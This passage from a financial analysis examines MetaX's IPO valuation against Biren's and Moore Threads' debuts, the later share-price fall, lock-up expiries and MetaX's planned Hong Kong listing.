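Biren listed in Hong Kong on 2 January 2026, two weeks after MetaX, and rose 76% on its first day. Retail investors had applied for more than 2,300 times the shares set aside for them (Cha and Li, 2026, *AI chip designer Biren’s shares surge 76% on debut in Hong Kong*), so enthusiasm was not obviously weaker than for MetaX. Biren's gain was about three times the 23% average for large Hong Kong listings between 2020 and 2025.

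The comparison with Biren makes it likely that much of MetaX's 693% rise came from how Shanghai prices and trades new shares, on top of real demand for Chinese GPU companies. The comparison is imperfect because Biren was on the US Entity List and had much lower revenue. Investors might pay less for Biren for both reasons, but these don't obviously explain its smaller rise, since the people who set its offer price also knew about them.

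### Was it a bubble?

The argument that the shares were overpriced starts with how much growth buyers were counting on. Frost & Sullivan forecast a Chinese AI chip market of 1.34 trillion yuan in 2029, as Xu reports. If MetaX held 1% of that market, roughly its 2024 share by Bernstein Research's estimate, its revenue would be 13.4 billion yuan. Buyers at the first day's close were therefore paying 25 times the revenue MetaX might earn four years later. The company had never made a profit, and analysts ranked it behind Huawei and Cambricon. MetaX itself had warned investors against blindly following others into new shares.

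One counterargument is that past revenue is a poor measure of a company growing this fast. MetaX is on course for about 4.3 billion yuan of revenue in 2026, nearly six times the 2024 figure. Its closing market value in December 2025 was 77 times that 2026 revenue, which is still very expensive but far below the multiple of 447 based on 2024 revenue. Cambricon looked even more expensive in December 2025 and has since reported record results.

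The expected growth came, but the share price still fell. In a September 2026 headline, 魏 valued the shares about to come out of lock-up at 6.8 billion yuan, or roughly 487 yuan each. When the third-quarter results appeared, 凤凰网 called MetaX a 180-billion-yuan company in a headline that also mentioned a plunge of more than 50%, presumably from the peak. That valuation works out at about 450 yuan a share, so anyone who bought at the first day's close had lost nearly half their money. The first-day price was too high even though the business did well. The offer price still looks low, since those who paid it had more than quadrupled their money.

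Moore Threads seems to have held up better. Dina (2026) reports a 420% rise in *Moore Threads plans a Hong Kong listing after its shares surged 420%*. If that is measured from the offer price, the shares in August were close to their first-day closing price.

### Lock-ups and the Hong Kong listing

If scarcity was holding the price up, it should have fallen as more shares became tradable. The first release, on 17 June 2026, added only 389,622 shares by MetaX's count, taking the float to 18.5 million. The next, on 17 September, freed the institutions' remaining 14 million shares and raised the float to 8.1% of the total. But the price had already fallen about 40% before that second release. Some holders may have sold early in anticipation, but the small float could not keep the shares at 830 yuan by itself. Competition from other GPU shares may also have mattered. MetaX was only the second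 GPU company on a mainland exchange when it listed, and several more have since become available to investors. The most recent is Denglin, which raised HK$1.41 billion in November, according to TechNode's *Chinese GPU maker Denglin Technology raises HK$1.41 billion in Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

Early investors' one-year lock-ups end on 17 December 2026, the first anniversary of the listing, but the date should be less risky for MetaX than such dates normally are. At most 12 million shares, or 3% of the company, will become free to sell. These are about 4 million of the early investors' original shares and the strategic investors' holdings. In March 2025 MetaX multiplied each old share by 24. The shares this created count as newly acquired, so investors must hold them for three years, until March 2028, when a much larger number will become free to sell.

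Before then, MetaX wants to sell more shares by listing in Hong Kong as well. Under the plan, which it announced in June 2026, the new shares would equal at most 5% of its total after the sale. The money would pay for new GPUs, software, supply-chain investment and possible acquisitions, according to Chen (2026), in *China’s Nvidia challenger MetaX eyes Hong Kong share sale*. MetaX nominated Gao Bo, a permanent resident of Hong Kong, as an independent director to prepare its board for the listing (MetaX, 2026).

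Five per cent would be about 21 million shares, roughly half as many as MetaX sold in Shanghai. At 450 yuan each, they would raise 9.5 billion yuan, more than twice what the Shanghai listing raised, although companies often have to accept a lower price in Hong Kong. MetaX would also receive the money in a currency it can use abroad, which would help it pay any foreign suppliers it still has.

According to unnamed sources in *Chinese GPU start-up MetaX confidentially files for Hong Kong listing* (Chan, 2026), MetaX filed confidentially in July and aimed to list in Hong Kong by the end of 2026. As of early December, it had apparently not yet begun trading there.
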